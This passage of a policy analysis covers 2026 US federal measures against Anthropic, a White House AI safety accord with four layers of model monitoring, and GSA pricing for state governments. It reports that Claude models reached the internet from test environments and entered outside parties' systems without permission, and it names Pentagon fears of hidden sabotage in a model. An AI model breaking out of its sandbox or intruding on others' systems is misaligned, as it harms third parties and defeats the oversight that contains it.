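The export order is the one clear case in 2026 of a federal measure against Anthropic changing what state governments could use. It restricted Anthropic as the seller, and Anthropic shut the models down for everyone, including states the order did not mention. The two supply-chain designations restricted certain buyers, but not ordinary state offices. Another such export order is probably a greater risk to a state that depends on Claude than the Pentagon's label. The Washington Examiner's story on the California deal mentioned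 the label and the limits on Anthropic's models together, but they came from different departments for different reasons.

### Lutnick and Michael disagree in public

President Trump softened toward Anthropic before the controls ended. He met Amodei at the G7 summit in France on June 17. According to Yellow's *Why Did Trump Ease His Anthropic Threat View After G7?*, when asked whether he considered Anthropic a threat, he said, "Well, not now. But a week ago, maybe." *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) describes a White House meeting in early August on the voluntary review of new models, where Anthropic was among the leading AI companies present.

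Lutnick went further in an interview on September 1 at a G20 meeting in North Carolina. Asked whether he trusted Amodei, he answered, "We trust Anthropic," and added, "They've done what we asked. They're back on the right side." Axios' *Lutnick* (2026) credited much of the improvement in relations to Tom Brown, an Anthropic co-founder who had spoken several times with Lutnick and with Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. Lutnick introduced Brown to the visiting ministers, and Brown praised a Trump post about data centers.

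On September 3, Emil Michael, the Pentagon official who had written the memorandum behind the label, replied on X that Anthropic was "still a designated Supply Chain Risk" at the department and for the companies that supply it. Curi (2026) concluded in *Top Pentagon official reaffirms Anthropic blacklist despite Lutnick comments* that the administration was "not entirely aligned".

Michael was right about the law, since the Section 4713 designation was still in force. Lutnick has no power to remove a Pentagon label, so both men could maintain their positions indefinitely.

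Their disagreement still weakens the Pentagon's case, because that case depends on a judgment that Anthropic's leaders can't be trusted. Lutnick, whose department had just spent two weeks examining the company's most powerful models, came to the opposite judgment. But his reason, "They've done what we asked," suggests that trust depended on the company's cooperation as well as on the safety of its models, and that the administration could withdraw it the next time Anthropic refused something.

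### The accord and the October discount

On September 29, four days after the D.C. Circuit panel ruled for the Pentagon, Amodei met with President Trump at the White House and signed a pact on AI safety.

The other companies behind the White House Accord on Super Intelligence were Google, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. ("Super intelligence" is the administration's new term for AI.) As Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, explained, the accord says that companies training and deploying the most advanced models should have four layers of control:

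1. monitoring of what a model can do and how it behaves, during training and in use
2. an internal team that checks whether the monitoring works
3. an independent outside auditor or evaluator
4. a committee of independent board members that receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes problems

The accord is voluntary and creates no new legal requirements. Trump called it morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves. David Sacks, his AI adviser, said the companies were "accepting responsibility", while Amodei told reporters the accord was only "a start" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*).

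Anthropic's signature on the accord seems inconsistent with the Pentagon's position. Michael's memorandum warned that Anthropic might hide something harmful in a future model, but the accord relies on Anthropic to look for such problems and to hire the auditor who checks. The signature still doesn't prove that the White House considered the company safe, because a president who wants AI companies to accept controls has good reason to include one he distrusts.

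The accord also calls for companies to make sure their models don't break into other systems. By then Anthropic had reported four cases in which Claude models reached the internet from test environments and got into outside parties' systems without permission. For a state security officer, these cases are more useful evidence about Claude than Anthropic's quarrel with the Pentagon, because they concern what the model did. They don't justify singling out Anthropic, since OpenAI and Meta had disclosed similar incidents and the Pentagon kept buying from OpenAI.

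Civilian agencies, meanwhile, got a newer model in September, when Anthropic added Fable 5.1 to its government platform, according to FedScoop's *Anthropic adds Fable 5.1 to Claude for Government* (2026). GSA's $1 offer, which Gruenbaum had declared over in February, was available again and had been extended to October 31, according to Will's *Anthropic extends its GSA OneGov deal for Claude by one month* (2026).

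GSA and Anthropic replaced it on October 27 with a 40 percent discount, eight months after GSA dropped Claude on the President's orders. FedScoop's *GSA expands OneGov agreement with Anthropic, touting steep discounts* (2026) reported that the discount applies to usage, which Anthropic measures in tokens (short pieces of text), and requires no minimum purchase. Anthropic's *Expanding our partnership with GSA* (2026) added that the discount is also available to state, local, tribal and territorial governments.

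California's 50 percent discount is larger, but it applies to the price of a seat. A department that wanted to build Claude into a public website would pay for usage instead, so GSA's terms might suit it better. Neither announcement explains whether a department could combine the two offers.

Anthropic said about 500 federal, state and local government organizations were using Claude by then. It also said weekly users of its government version had grown about eightfold since February, and that use across federal civilian agencies had grown about twentyfold in a year. The company gave no user totals, so the growth could have started from a small base. It estimated that the discount would save governments $1 billion. To save that much at 40 percent off, governments would have to spend about $1.5 billion on Claude, so the estimate is also a sales forecast.

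### Who labeled the supplier, and who followed

| Supplier | Who acted first in the US | Main concern | Who followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kaspersky | Department of Homeland Security, 2017 | Russia could use the software's access to files | Congress; states including Maryland and Texas |
| Huawei | Federal government | China could use the network equipment to spy | States including Maryland and Texas |
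| TikTok | Some states and federal bodies | China could get users' data from the app's owner | Congress; more than half the states |
| DeepSeek | States and some federal bodies, early 2025 | The company stores users' data in China | More states |
| Anthropic (label) | The Pentagon, March 2026 | The company might sabotage or disable its model over a disagreement about use | Defense contractors, who had to; no state publicly known |
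| Anthropic (export controls) | Commerce Department, June 2026 | Users might get around Fable 5's safeguards | Nobody; Commerce withdrew them after 18 days |

States sometimes followed Washington even when it lacked proof. When Homeland Security acted against Kaspersky, it relied mainly on what Russia could do with the software, and Maryland and Texas later accepted a similar prediction about several Chinese products. In those cases, a foreign government had legal power over the supplier and a plausible reason to spy on American officials. The Pentagon's prediction about Anthropic involved no foreign government. For it to come true, the company would have to ruin its own business by sabotaging a customer, and a state office that uses Claude to process permits has even less reason than the Pentagon to expect that.

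Party explains little of how states treated Anthropic. Texas has a Republican governor and has banned more technology than most states, yet it joined Anthropic's program on the same day as California. Most other states probably saw that the label didn't apply to them and carried on as before. None has published a review of the Pentagon's evidence, so we can't conclude that they studied it and found it weak.
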